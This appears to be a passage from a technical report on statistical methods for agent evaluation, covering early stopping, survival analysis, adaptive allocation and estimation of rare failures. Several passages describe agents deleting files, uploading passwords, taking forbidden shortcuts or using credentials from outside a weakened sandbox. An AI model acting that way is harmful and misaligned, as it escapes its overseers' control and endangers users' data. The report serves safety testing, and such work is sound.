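To limit the overall false alarm rate to 5%, Sadhuka and colleagues would use α = 4.5% and δ = 0.5%, which requires 116 successes. Agent A would need about 232 episodes to produce them, at a cost of $23,200. This is more than the whole fixed comparison of A and B costs, and estimating the ratio takes more episodes. The guarantee also assumes that future successful episodes resemble the earlier ones, which may not be true after the agent is updated.

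In tests on six sets of mathematics and general questions, E-valuator kept false alarms below the chosen limit. On HotpotQA, with a limit of 40%, it flagged 78% of failures and 31% of successes. Using the verifier's raw scores instead flagged 84% of failures but 60% of successes. Both false alarm rates are much higher than an evaluator would want. On MATH, E-valuator used 84% of the tokens, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. That loss might be acceptable for a service that wants to save computing, but an evaluation would underestimate the agent by eight points.

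*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) predicts failure from the model's internal activations, which gave useful signals earlier than its visible behaviour. With three small models in two simulated environments, stopping episodes early saved 25% to 60% of tokens while aiming to keep 90% of successful episodes. Losing the other 10% would lower agent B's measured success rate from 70% to 63%. Guaranteeing with 95% confidence that at most 1% of successful episodes are lost would take at least 299 successful episodes.

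### Correcting predictions with completed episodes

An evaluator can estimate the bias of a predictor by choosing some episodes at random and running them to completion. Suppose a predictor expects success in 60 of 75 shortened episodes, or 80%. In another 25 episodes, it expects 19 successes but the agent achieves 17, so the predictions are 8 points too high. The corrected success rate is 80% − 8% = 72%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general formula:

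estimate = λ × (mean prediction, shortened episodes) + mean of (outcome − λ × prediction), completed episodes

The weight λ determines how much the estimate relies on predictions. The example uses λ = 1. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the completed episodes. The estimate is unbiased for any λ chosen in advance, even if the predictor is biased, as long as the completed episodes are a random sample. If staff finish only the episodes that look promising, the correction will be biased.

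*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that a predictor explaining half the variance in outcomes halves the number of completed cases needed. The paper's formulas become unreliable with fewer than about 20 completed cases. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) recommends bootstrap intervals for small samples.

The rule of thumb is too optimistic for agents because the evaluator has to pay for the first part of an episode to get a prediction. Suppose early stopping ends 35% of episodes, predicts the outcomes of 95% of those correctly, and lowers the average cost of an episode from $100 to $70. If the evaluator instead lets a random half of those episodes run to the end, the average cost rises to $85. For agent B, the corrected estimate costs about 8% less than an equally precise estimate from full episodes. If a fifth continue, nothing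 is saved. If a tenth continue, the estimate costs about 28% more, because each prediction error in the sample counts as ten.

In a small evaluation, it may therefore be better to check the predictor than to correct it. The evaluator could run 20 of the stopped episodes to the end, for about $1,700, and abandon early stopping if three or more predictions are wrong. This rule would reject a predictor that is 78% accurate in about 85% of evaluations, but one that is 97% accurate in only 2%.

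### Token and time limits

Most evaluations already end some episodes early by limiting tokens or time. Such a limit affects long tasks most. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* (2026), the number of tokens an agent needs rises almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from millions for an hour-long task to billions for a week-long one. About 8% of the institute's short cybersecurity tasks were solved only with limits of 10 million tokens or more. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated time horizon at 80% success from roughly 2 hours to 14.

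Larger limits help much less on some benchmarks than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) compared the usual published limits with larger ones. Success rose by about 12 points on FrontierMath and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, but by only 1.3 points on TerminalBench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro, two software benchmarks whose usual limits were already large. An episode counted as a success if any of its submitted answers was right, so part of the gain on the expert questions may come from extra guesses.

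An agent that fails after reaching the limit might also have failed with a higher one. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench security tasks it failed, yet a much larger token budget barely improved its success rate.

How to score an episode that reaches its token limit without success depends on the estimand. The episode is a failure if the estimand is success within that limit, say 10 million tokens, but it is censored if the estimand is success with as many tokens as the agent needs. An evaluator who records when each success occurs can calculate the success rate at every lower limit from one set of episodes run with a high limit. This works only if the agent would behave the same way under the lower limit, which is doubtful if it has access to the number of tokens it has left.

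### Survival analysis for unfinished episodes

Survival analysis uses the information in censored episodes without guessing their outcomes. Suppose ten episodes start with an eight-hour limit. Two succeed after two hours, and a server failure ends three others at four hours. Of the remaining five, two succeed after six hours and three reach the limit.

At each time a success occurs, the Kaplan–Meier method takes the share of episodes still under observation that continue without success, then multiplies these shares together. The share is 8/10 at two hours and 3/5 at six hours, when only five episodes were still under observation. The estimated chance of no success within eight hours is 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, so the estimated success rate is 52%. Counting the three interrupted episodes as failures would give 40%, and dropping them would give 57%.

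The restricted mean time combines speed and reliability in one number. It is the average time to success, counting eight hours for any episode that has not succeeded by then. It equals the area under the Kaplan–Meier curve, which is 2 × 1 + 4 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.48 ≈ 6.2 hours.

These calculations assume uninformative censoring, which means that the interrupted episodes had the same chance of later success as those that continued. This is reasonable if a random server failure interrupted them, but not if staff stopped the three agents because they were repeating the same steps without progress. The success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on how those three episodes would have ended. Stops by EarlyEval or E-valuator always break the assumption, because these methods choose which episodes to stop by their expected outcome. A token limit can also break it when the analysis measures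 time in hours, since stuck agents may use tokens faster.

Definite failures should not be treated as censored. If the three agents had submitted wrong answers at four hours, they could no longer succeed, and the correct estimate would be 40%. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), which evaluates robots that move objects between bins, censors timeouts but counts an object lost outside the workspace as a task that will never succeed. By restricted mean time, the best robot policy it tested was about seven times slower than a person operating the same robot.

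Arkhangelskiy compared whole curves of success over time and could distinguish the policies in each of two pairs with 25 to 30 episodes per policy on each object, while tests of the success rate at a fixed time could not. However, two curves can differ because one policy is faster, even if both eventually succeed equally often. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same methods to language-model agents. It measures how many steps they take before making a claim that ends the episode, with censoring at step 20.

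### Harmful acts late in an episode

Early stopping is riskier when measuring safety, because an agent can do harm after its task outcome is clear. Shi, Sun and colleagues describe a software repair in which the agent made its only edit to the source code at step 23 of 45, then spent the remaining steps testing. Stopping at step 23 would have recorded the right outcome but missed 22 steps in which an agent could delete files or upload a password.

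Suppose 4% of full episodes contain a harmful act, early stopping ends 35% of all episodes, and three quarters of the harmful acts in those episodes would come after the stop. If harmful acts are equally common in the episodes that stop early and the rest, the measured rate falls to about 3%. If they occur only in the episodes that stop early, perhaps because stuck agents try forbidden shortcuts, it falls to 1%. A small sample of completed episodes would not reliably reveal the problem, since a sample of 20 has a 44% chance of containing no harmful act.

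Sadhuka and colleagues suggest using E-valuator to detect harmful trajectories early, but their experiments tested only whether answers were correct. Until there is evidence that such a method works, evaluators should run safety episodes to their normal end, unless they only need to know whether an episode contains any harmful act. In that case, they can stop as soon as they confirm one. Measuring the total damage would still require the rest of the episode.

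## Choosing which agent or task gets the next episode

After each episode, the evaluator chooses which agent to run next and on which task. The comparisons so far gave every agent the same number of episodes. Whether an unequal split is better depends on the evaluator's aim. An evaluator who wants an accurate average should run more episodes on tasks whose outcomes are hard to predict. For comparing two agents, a nearly even split is usually best. To find the best of many agents, the evaluator should stop testing the weak ones early.

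### Neyman allocation

In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman showed how to divide a sample among groups so that the overall average is as precise as possible. Suppose group h contains N_h tasks, its outcomes have a standard deviation σ_h, and an episode on one of its tasks costs c_h. For a given budget, the variance of the overall mean is smallest when the number of episodes in each group follows

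n_h ∝ N_h × σ_h / √c_h

When costs are equal, the last factor drops out, which leaves the original Neyman allocation. For example, suppose an agent succeeds on 98% of the tasks in one half of a benchmark and 50% in the other. The standard deviations are 0.14 and 0.50, so 22% of the episodes should go to the easy half. This allocation makes the variance of the estimated mean 24% lower than an even split would.

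The same rule applies to a comparison of two agents, with each agent as a group and N_h the same for both. Agents A and B have standard deviations of 0.50 and 0.46, so the best split is 52 to 48, which reduces the variance of the difference by only 0.2% compared with an equal split.

Unequal costs matter more, but less than one might expect. Suppose two agents have equal variances, but an episode costs $100 with one and $400 with the other. The cheap agent should then run twice as often. To match the precision of 91 episodes each, the evaluator needs about 137 episodes of the cheap agent and 68 of the expensive one. This costs about $41,000 instead of $45,500, a saving of 10%. If one agent costs r times as much as the other, the best split costs

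(1 + √r)² / [2(1 + r)]

times as much as equal numbers. At r = 25 the saving is 31%, and it can never reach 50%. An unequal split also leaves some episodes without a partner on the same task, and pairing saved about half the cost in the earlier example. So an evaluator who can pair the agents should usually do that first.

### Thompson sampling and the ECMO trial

Unlike Neyman's rule, which depends on the spread of the outcomes, response-adaptive randomization usually depends on which option is ahead. Its best-known form, Thompson sampling, gives each option the next trial with a probability equal to the posterior probability that it is the best. To do this, the evaluator draws one success rate at random from each agent's posterior and runs the agent with the highest draw.

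Suppose A and B start with uniform priors, A fails its first episode and B succeeds in its first. A's posterior is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 2, so the chance that its success rate is below x is 2x − x². B's posterior has parameters 2 and 1, with density 2x. The probability that B is better is

∫₀¹ 2x(2x − x²) dx = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6 ≈ 83%

B therefore has an 83% chance of getting the next episode. This rises to 90% if B succeeds again and falls to 70% if B fails. The rule reacts strongly to very little data. If two agents each succeed half the time, there is a 50% chance that one succeeds and the other fails in their first episodes, and the rule is then five times as likely to choose the one that succeeded.

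In 1985, Robert Bartlett and his team published a trial of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, in critically ill newborns. They believed the usual treatment was much more dangerous, so they used a "play-the-winner" rule, which makes a treatment more likely to be assigned after a patient survives on it and less likely after a patient dies. Pawel and Held (2026) describe the trial patient by patient in *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization*. The first infant received ECMO and survived. The second received the usual treatment and died. The next ten all received ECMO and survived, and the investigators stopped the trial.

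The comparison depended on one control patient. Even if the treatments were equally good, the only death among the 12 infants would have had a 1 in 12 chance of being that patient's, so Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.083. If six infants had received each treatment, and all those on ECMO had survived while all the controls died, the p-value would have been 0.002, but five more infants would have died. In Pawel and Held's Bayesian reanalysis, the probability that ECMO was better is 99% if equal treatments are ruled out in advance, but 86% if equality is given a prior probability of 50%. Critics questioned whether this was a proper randomized trial. Later trials confirmed the benefit, and ECMO is now a standard treatment.

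The ethical argument for such a design was that more infants would receive the better treatment. That argument doesn't apply to agent testing, except in tests on live customers, because a failed episode in a test environment harms nobody. Adaptive allocation therefore has to be justified by its efficiency.

### Power and bias after adaptive allocation

When comparing two agents, giving more episodes to the one that is ahead usually reduces efficiency. If a share f of the episodes goes to one agent and the variances are equal, the comparison has 4f(1 − f) times the information of an even split. *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (Song, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 36 studies, cites a simulation with 116 patients in which an adaptive rule gave 88% of them the better treatment. Its power was 24%, compared with 90% for equal randomization.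 By the formula above, even a fixed 88:12 split of the 116 patients would give only as much information as an even split of about 49.

They also cite a simulated trial of 600 patients in which an adaptive design had 85% power, against 74% for equal randomization, with nearly the same false positive rate. The gain probably came from the analysis, which adjusted for patients' characteristics in the adaptive design but was an ordinary t-test under equal randomization. The adaptive allocation gave the better treatment to only 58% of patients, and by itself would have slightly reduced the information from the trial. An evaluator can adjust for task difficulty without adaptive allocation.

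Adaptive allocation can also bias the estimates. Suppose an evaluator gives an agent a second episode only if the first succeeds. An agent with a true success rate of 50% fails the first episode half the time, and its observed rate is then 0%. Otherwise, its observed rate averages 75%. The overall average is 37.5%, because testing stops after an early failure and later successes can't offset it. Researchers have studied this problem less than hypothesis tests. Song and colleagues found numerical results on power in 26 of the 32 studies where it was relevant, and on false positives in 23 of 32. Only 8 of 35 measured bias, and 5 of 12 measured the coverage of intervals.

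When Thompson sampling chooses the next agent, ordinary confidence intervals can fail even in large samples, particularly when the best agents are equally good. Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, explain that the chance variation that puts one agent ahead also determines how many more episodes it gets, so the agents' shares of episodes never settle at fixed values. They prove that the intervals become valid in large samples if Thompson sampling either draws from wider distributions or adds a bonus for agents with few episodes. Both changes give weaker agents more episodes. The proof concerns very long experiments, so it gives little assurance that the intervals will be valid in an evaluation with 100 episodes.

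A small evaluation can instead limit how far the allocation departs from an even split. Investigators often begin with a period of equal randomization, and keep every probability between 10% and 90% afterwards. Pawel and Held propose a method that includes the possibility that the options are equally good. The probability of running B next is then

P(B is better) + ½ × P(they are equal)

Suppose the prior probability that A and B are equal is 75%. After one failure by A and one success by B, B has a 61% chance of getting the next episode, compared with 83% without this prior. In simulations, this prior worked about as well as Thompson sampling with limits of 10% and 90% and a gradual start. Both methods reduced bias and false positives, but they also reduced the share of patients who got the better treatment.

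The analysis can also correct for uneven allocation. Inverse-probability weighting divides each outcome by the probability with which the rule chose that agent, then divides the sum by the total number of episodes. A success by an agent that had a 20% chance of running counts as five. This removes the bias, but the estimate can be very noisy without a minimum probability, because a success at a probability of 2% counts as 50.

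The evaluator can use a randomization test to check for a difference between agents. If the agents are interchangeable, each outcome would have been the same whichever agent had run. The evaluator therefore keeps the outcomes in their original order, replays the allocation rule thousands of times with new random numbers, and calculates the share of replays that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. This share is the p-value, and it is valid even in small samples. The test needs randomness in the allocation, so it does not work with a rule that always runs the current leader.

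### When the model, website or scorer changes

Drift is a change in success rates during the evaluation that is unrelated to the agents' quality. A provider may update a hosted model, a website may change its layout, or the developer of an automated judge may release a new version. If the change affects both agents alike, equal allocation throughout the run largely protects the comparison. Adaptive allocation loses this protection because it gives the agents different shares of the episodes before and after the change.

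Suppose A and B both succeed half the time and each runs 30 episodes. B happens to be slightly ahead, so it gets 50 of the next 60 episodes. An update to the scorer raises both success rates to 70% for those 60 episodes. On average, A now has 22 successes in 40 episodes, or 55%, and B has 50 in 80, or 62.5%. The gap of 7.5 points comes entirely from the scorer update, and a rule that favours the leader would keep sending episodes to B.

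Comparing the agents separately within each period and then combining the differences removes this gap. This requires enough episodes of both agents in every period, which is another reason for a minimum share. Evaluators can also fix the versions of models and scorers, save copies of websites, and run both agents on each task at about the same time. Few of these steps help if the provider changes a hosted model without notice, because only one of the two agents might use that model. Pawel and Held say their method still needs testing under changes over time, among other conditions.

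Long episodes further weaken the case for Thompson sampling, because it can update only on finished episodes. If 50 day-long episodes run in parallel, it has no results from them to use until they end.

### Finding the best of many agents

Adaptive allocation is more useful when there are many candidates, because the evaluator doesn't need precise estimates for the weak ones. A multi-arm multi-stage trial compares several new treatments with one shared control and drops the unpromising ones at planned interim analyses. Comparing four new agents with a reference agent A would take 728 episodes in four separate comparisons, but only 455 if they share A's episodes. A common rule gives the control √K times as many patients as each of K new treatments. With four new agents and equal variances, A runs twice as many episodes as each new agent, and the total falls to about 410.

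Dropping agents early saves more. If the evaluator checks the results after 31 of 91 episodes per agent and drops every new agent that is behind A, an agent no better than A has about a 50% chance of being dropped, and each such drop saves $6,000. An agent with B's true rate of 70% has only a 5% chance of being dropped. These sample sizes don't account for the stricter thresholds needed to test four agents at once.

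In best-arm identification, there is no reference agent, and the goal is only to find the best candidate. Sequential halving, a simple method, divides the budget equally among rounds and removes the worse half of the candidates after each round. With eight agents and 240 episodes, each agent runs 10 episodes in the first round. The best four then run 20 more each, and the last two run 40 more each. The finalists end with 70 episodes each, compared with 30 under an even split.

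If B competes with one agent that succeeds 50% of the time and six that succeed 20% of the time, an even split identifies B in about 95% of evaluations and sequential halving in about 99%. Sequential halving is less reliable when the rivals are close to B. If all seven succeed 50% of the time, the first round alone removes B in about 12% of evaluations. With any method, the winner's observed score tends to be too high, because luck helped it win.

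*Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) introduces *GittinsEval*, which chooses among configurations, such as combinations of model, prompt and temperature, and accounts for the cost of testing each one. Each configuration's Gittins index is the guaranteed score at which the evaluator would be indifferent between accepting that score and paying to test the configuration further. The index is high when a configuration looks good, its score is still uncertain or it is cheap to run. The method tests the configuration with the highest index on another batch of questions and updates that configuration's posterior. It stops when the configuration with the highest index has already answered every question.

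The evaluator can also stop earlier and choose the configuration with the highest posterior mean minus one standard deviation. Subtracting the standard deviation makes it less likely that a configuration is chosen because of a few lucky answers.

In *GittinsEval*, Xie and colleagues replayed stored answers to short questions. Their method often found a configuration almost as good as the best for 1% to 2% of the cost of testing everything, and its stopping rule usually ended testing at 1% to 10% of that cost. The better of the method's two variants used priors based on average scores from the same data, which would not be available in a new evaluation.

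These percentages would not carry over to long tasks. One of the datasets had 122 configurations and 1,000 questions, so 1% of it is 1,220 answers, or ten per configuration. The same number of agent episodes would cost $122,000. A benchmark with 20 tasks has far less redundancy to remove, since ten episodes per agent would already be half of a full pass through the tasks.

### Spreading episodes over tasks

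Neyman allocation can make the estimate of a mean score much more precise, but it requires standard deviations that the evaluator does not know in advance. Three recent papers propose ways to estimate them. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) updates its estimates after each new outcome. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small pilot run. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) predicts them from a weaker model's answers. None of the three papers tested its method on long agent episodes.

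| Source | What it tested | Gain over a non-adaptive sample |
|---|---|---|
| Morikawa and colleagues | A text classifier's errors on online comments | Squared error about 7% to 14% lower |
| Shen and colleagues | Repeated single answers to mathematics, science and coding questions | Variance 13% lower at 8 answers per question, 34% lower at 64 |
| Liu and colleagues | Exam questions and questions about images | Squared error up to 28% lower, 23% fewer labels on average |

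Estimating each standard deviation from a few episodes and plugging it into Neyman's formula can fail badly. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on a group of tasks has an 81% chance of succeeding in both of two pilot episodes. If it does, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the group gets no more episodes. In one simulation by Morikawa and colleagues, a rule of this type had up to 79 times the squared error of the ideal allocation.

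*TS-Neyman* avoids this by applying Thompson sampling to the variances. One more episode in a group that already has n_h would reduce the variance of the mean in proportion to

N_h² × σ_h² / [n_h(n_h + 1)]

The method draws a value of σ_h² for each group from its posterior and runs the next episode in the group with the largest draw. A group with only two episodes has a wide posterior, so its draw is sometimes large enough to earn it another episode. In the same simulation, the squared error stayed within about 15% of the ideal.

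Shen and colleagues treat each question as its own group. They run a pilot with the same number of answers to every question and use a hierarchical model to estimate the variances. They then collect most of the remaining answers on questions where the evaluated model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Because the pilot results affect the allocation, pooling all the answers to each question could bias the score, so they calculate separate means for the two stages and combine them with weights fixed in advance.

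To reduce time spent waiting for the pilot, the software starts some of the likely second-stage runs early and discards those it doesn't need. At 8 answers per question, the method still took 11% longer than a uniform run of the same size. A larger uniform run with about the same precision took only 4% longer, so the method had no clear benefit. At 64 answers, the method took 7% longer and the larger uniform run took 43% longer. METR's six episodes per task are below the range in which the method clearly helped.

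The benefit also depends on whether the evaluator wants to estimate performance on the benchmark's own tasks or on a wider population of tasks. In the earlier GPT-5 example, only a third of the tasks had mixed results. Sending all repeated episodes to that third would reduce the within-task variance of the score by two thirds, which is valuable if only the benchmark's tasks matter. For a wider population, most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the sample, so with six episodes per task, even this perfect allocation would reduce the total variance by only about 5%.

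Liu and colleagues avoid a pilot with the expensive model by having a weaker model answer every question ten times. They sort the questions into five groups by how much the answers differ in meaning, then sample at a somewhat higher rate from the groups in which the weaker model was inconsistent. With their settings, no group gets more than 5/3 times as many labels per question as another, so much of the gain probably comes from the grouping rather than the uneven sampling.

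They also found that a related approach, which weights each question individually, did no better than random sampling. If the weaker model is confident about a question that is hard for the stronger model, that question is unlikely to be selected and has a very large weight. Sampling evenly within groups avoids such weights.

For agents, the weaker model's attempts may cost more than they save. One benchmark in this study has 198 questions, and the weaker model answers each one ten times, for a total of 1,980 attempts. If the evaluator would otherwise pay for 70 episodes at $100 each, a 23% saving is about $1,600, so the method saves money only if the weaker agent's attempts cost less than about 81 cents each. Stored results from earlier agents would be a cheaper guide, where they exist.

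All these methods are designed to estimate an average precisely, which can leave important groups with few episodes. If an agent causes harm in 1% of episodes on one type of task, the standard deviation is 0.10, and Neyman's rule gives such tasks a fifth as many episodes as tasks on which harm occurs half the time. For this reason, Morikawa and colleagues recommend a minimum number of samples per group. A search for rare failures needs a different allocation.

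### Adaptive testing with item response theory

Some school examinations choose each question according to the student's previous answers. They rely on item response theory, which describes the chance of success on task i as

P_i = 1 / (1 + e^−(a_i θ − b_i))

where θ is the ability of the student or agent, b_i reflects the difficulty of the task, and a_i measures how sharply the task separates strong from weak agents. An episode's information about θ is a_i² × P_i(1 − P_i). If a_i is the same for all tasks, an episode with a 50% chance of success is therefore worth almost three with a 90% chance. After each outcome, the evaluator updates θ and chooses the task with the most information.

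METR's time horizon uses a similar curve, with task length in place of difficulty. The tasks nearest an agent's horizon are the most informative, and METR's suite lacked such tasks for the best models.

Adaptive testing needs estimates of a_i and b_i from many earlier agents. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, reports that methods that reuse earlier results may lose some of their advantage when new models are much better than earlier ones, and that random sampling can then do about as well. It also lists two other drawbacks: choosing tasks one at a time takes longer, and agents that attempt different tasks are harder to compare. Of the eight adaptive methods in the survey's comparison table, only *IRT-Agent* is for coding agents.

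Ability also differs from the average success rate. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that agents with equal accuracy can have different ability estimates, because the effect of an error depends on the task's a_i. A company that wants to know what share of its refunds an agent will handle correctly needs the success rate on a representative sample of refunds. An adaptive test can estimate this rate only by predicting the results of the tasks it skipped, so the evaluator should run a random sample of those tasks to check the predictions.

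## Estimating rare failures

Suppose agent B completes the 91 episodes of the fixed comparison without deleting a file it should have kept. Its observed rate of harmful deletions is zero, but its true rate may be higher, and a developer who plans to run B millions of times needs to know how much higher.

### What a clean record shows

If harmful deletions occur independently with probability p per episode, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

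p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 91 episodes, the limit is 3.2%. At any higher failure rate, B would have had less than a 5% chance of completing them all with no failures. For n episodes, the limit is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

This is the one-sided form of the Clopper–Pearson interval. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use the two-sided form to bound how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. The two-sided form reserves half of the 5% error probability for the lower limit, so 91 clean episodes give an upper limit of 4.0%. If the evaluator only wants to rule out high rates, the one-sided form is better because it gives a tighter upper limit from the same data.

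| Rate to rule out | Episodes needed with no failures | Cost | Episodes needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | $5,900 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | $29,900 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $299,500 | 4,742 |

Even a good agent, with a true failure rate of 0.1%, has a 26% chance of missing the standard by failing at least once in 299 episodes. The evaluator might then extend the run to 473 episodes and allow the one failure. Under this two-step plan, an agent whose true failure rate is exactly 1% would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it gets a second chance.

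Repeating tasks raises the upper limit on the failure rate further. If the agent either always fails or always succeeds on a given task, 300 failure-free episodes on 50 tasks count as only 50, and the upper limit is 5.8% instead of 1%.

METR arrives at a similar number, estimating that measuring a time horizon at 99% success would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. Its enlarged suite has 228 tasks across all lengths. Diversity matters because a narrow set could leave out the type of task that the agent fails in real use.

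METR adds that faulty scoring must affect far fewer than 1% of the tasks. If 1% of tasks were impossible to pass, a perfect agent would have only a 5% chance of passing 299 tasks without a failure. When the failures being counted are harmful acts, missed detections are the more dangerous scoring error. If the scorer catches only half of these acts, 299 apparently clean episodes rule out only true rates above 2%, rather than above 1%.

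### Comparing two low rates

Small differences between rare failures are extremely expensive to measure. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports results from Anthropic's safety tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the agent. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

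Distinguishing a failure rate of 3.1% from one of 3.3% takes roughly 120,000 independent scenarios per model, using the sample-size formula given at the start with 80% power and a two-sided α of 0.05. At $100 per scenario, testing both models would cost about $24 million. Running both models on the same scenarios could greatly reduce the number needed if they tend to fail on the same ones. But even in the best case, where Mythos 5.2 fails only where Opus 5.5 also does, the comparison takes about 4,000 shared scenarios. The two models should therefore count as tied unless the test was very large.

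By the same formula, distinguishing 39% from 3.3% takes only about 17 scenarios per model. The normal approximation is rough at that size, and Fisher's exact test needs about 21. A small test is enough to confirm a large safety improvement, but not to show that the remaining failure rate is low.

### Stopping when failures mount

An evaluator may want to stop a run as soon as an agent looks unsafe, particularly if it can reach real systems. Committees that monitor clinical trials often require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, because any delay would harm patients. The same approach makes sense for agents when a false alarm means a few days of review and a missed problem could be much worse.

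Suppose the evaluator would tolerate harm in 1% of episodes but wants to detect a rate of 5%. A bet against the 1% rate starts with a stake of 1. Each harmful episode multiplies the stake by 0.05/0.01 = 5, and each clean one by 0.95/0.99 ≈ 0.96. If the evaluator stops when the stake reaches 10, Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever stopping an acceptable agent to 10%. Two harmful episodes among the first 24 are enough to reach this threshold, since 5² × 0.9596²² ≈ 10.1. The table compares it with the threshold of 40 for declaring B more successful in the earlier betting test.

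| Stake needed | Stop when harmful episodes reach | Chance of stopping within 91 episodes if the true rate is 1% | If it is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 in the first 24, 3 in the first 64 or 4 in all 91 | 4.5% | 75% |
| 40 | 3 in the first 30, 4 in the first 70 or 5 in all 91 | 0.8% | 56% |

The safety stop uses none of the α reserved for declaring B more successful, because it can only prevent that declaration. For a severe failure, such as publishing a real password, the evaluator should stop after the first case. Monitoring several kinds of failure at once requires adjusting the thresholds further.

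### Importance sampling

Plain sampling wastes nearly all its episodes when failures are very rare. Importance sampling instead alters the agent so that it fails more often, and then corrects for the alteration. The evaluator runs N episodes with the altered agent and records y, the agent's full sequence of tokens, for each. If p(y) is the probability of that sequence under the real agent and q(y) its probability under the altered one, the estimated failure rate is

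(1/N) × sum of p(y) / q(y) over the failed episodes

Suppose the real agent fails once in 10,000 episodes and the altered one fails once in ten, because every way of failing is 1,000 times as likely. Each of the altered agent's failures then counts as 1/1,000 of a failure. The expected 100 failures in 1,000 episodes, weighted this way, give the correct rate of 0.0001, with a standard error of about 10% of the rate. Plain sampling would need about 1.1 million episodes for the same precision.

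The estimate is unbiased if the altered agent has some chance of producing every failure that the real agent could produce. But an unbiased estimate can be wrong nearly every time. Suppose the real agent also has a second way of failing, again with probability 0.0001, but the altered agent fails this way only once in a million episodes. In 99.9% of evaluations with 1,000 episodes, this failure never appears, and the evaluator would confidently report a total rate of about 0.0001, half the true value. In the rest, a single failure with a weight of 100 raises the estimate to about 0.1, which is 500 times too high. These rare overestimates bring the average over all evaluations up to the true rate.

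*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) creates the altered model by training a copy of the original to make the event more likely. A penalty limits how far the copy's token probabilities move from the original's. In tests on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, most of the events were the appearance of a chosen word, because the true probability of such events can be calculated independently. For a group of events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method used less than 1/800 of the compute needed for plain sampling, even counting the compute used for training. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million on GPT-2, 95% of estimates from 128 samples typically fell within a factor of about 15 of the true probability.

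The gain was much smaller for events that required three words, at most 35-fold when the order was fixed and 11-fold when it was free. When the order is free, the event can occur in more ways, and the altered model has to cover them all. Yang and colleagues also warn that the sample weights can look stable even when the altered model misses an important way for the event to occur, because those cases never appear in the sample.

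### Multilevel splitting

Splitting leaves the agent unchanged and gives extra attempts to episodes that are moving toward a failure. Suppose an agent can delete a production database only after finding an administrator's password and then connecting to the database. The evaluator starts 100 episodes, and ten find the password. The evaluator saves their states and restarts each ten times with new random choices. Of these 100 copies, five connect to the database. After 20 restarts of each, two of the new copies delete the data. The estimate is the product of the three conditional rates:

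0.10 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001

Each final copy represents 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 1/20,000 of the original sample, so two deletions give the same estimate. This weighting makes the estimate unbiased as long as every failure passes through the chosen stages. If the agent can also delete the data with a backup script that needs no password, the evaluator has already abandoned the episodes that would have shown this failure.

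*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that avoids this bias. At fixed points in the text, the method groups partial outputs that appear to carry similar risk and gives each group about the same number of continuations. Suppose ten partial outputs each have a weight of 0.1, and two of them look dangerous. The method randomly copies or drops outputs until each group has five. To keep each group's total weight the same, the five ordinary outputs then get a weight of 0.16 each and the five dangerous ones 0.04 each. The estimated failure rate is the combined weight of the outputs that end in failure. This estimate is unbiased however the evaluator forms the groups, because no group loses all its outputs, but poorly chosen groups make it noisy.

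In a test with a small story-writing model, plain sampling of about a million stories estimated the chance of a toxic story at 1.2 in 100,000. With 14,336 samples, grouping by the model's internal activations and later by a toxicity score was up to 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was 0.4 times as efficient, and random grouping 0.2 times. Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation of the estimates between runs was larger than the probability being estimated.

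The method also estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B complied with harmful requests, using 1,024 samples per run. For disinformation, where direct sampling had found a rate of 2.6%, the estimates from five runs had a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points. Direct sampling of the same size would have a standard error of about 0.50 points, so the method was no more precise. For requests about illegal goods, compliance was rarer, at 0.25%, and the standard deviation was less than half what direct sampling would give, though five runs are too few to measure this well.

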